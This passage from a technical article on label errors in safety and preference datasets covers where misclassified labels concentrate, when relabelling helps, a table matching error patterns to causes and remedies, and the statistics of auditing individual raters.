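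*PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most methods for robust training smooth, filter or reweight pairs but don't account for pairs that carry no preference, which shouldn't push the model in either direction. Reference reviewers can identify these pairs if they are allowed to answer "no clear difference", whereas a flip rate alone doesn't identify them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that people's inconsistency persists however much data a team collects. That is right for disagreements that raters would repeat, but too pessimistic about random slips, since the error bound above shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

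### Which cell holds the errors

Adjusting an estimate for label errors leaves the errors in the data. To remove them, a team has to find them, and the confusion matrix is a good place to start. In the example dataset of 10,000 items, the labeller made 475 false alarms and 50 misses. The false alarms are all among the 925 items labelled unsafe, so rereading those items, less than a tenth of the dataset, would find 90% of the errors.

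Rereading the 9,075 items labelled safe is a much worse idea, because only 50 of those labels are wrong. A reviewer who errs on 2% of items would leave about 180 wrong labels, more than three times as many as before. Relabelling helps only where the reviewers' error rate is lower than that of the labels they replace. To find the misses, the team should review the labelled-safe items with the highest risk scores and change a label only when two reviewers agree.

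The number of errors of each type matters less when one type does more harm than another. A team training a model to refuse harmful requests may reasonably put more effort into 50 misses than into 475 false alarms.

Whether to relabel, rewrite the policy or retrain raters depends on what the errors within a cell have in common.

| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over topics and raters, and the rater corrects them on a second look | Slips | Relabel the affected pile, or collect two labels per item |
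| Most raters make the same error on one kind of item | Unclear or unpopular rule | Decide what the rule should be, rewrite it, then relabel only those items |
| One rater or team makes them | Misread instructions | Retrain, then relabel that rater's items |
| An AI judge makes them on one kind of text | Gap in its instructions | Add the case to the instructions and test on a fresh reference set |
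| Preference flips that follow the order of the responses | Position bias | Randomise the order and ask in both orders |
| Preference flips on nearly equal responses | Close calls | Offer a tie option, or drop the pairs |

All the false alarms from Lin and colleagues' judge of spoken requests were on refusals with explanations, so one added rule might remove most of them. Relabelling the responses by hand would not stop the judge from making the same mistake on new ones. The dispute over piracy in Cisco's crime policy is harder to resolve, because retraining the annotators who went against the written rule would make sense only if the company really wanted that rule.

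Teams should be slow to single out a rater. Suppose an audit checks 40 labels from each of 20 raters, each with a true error rate of 5%. There is a 63% chance that at least one will show five or more errors, an apparent rate of 12.5% or worse. Checking a second batch of that rater's labels costs little and will usually show whether the problem is real.
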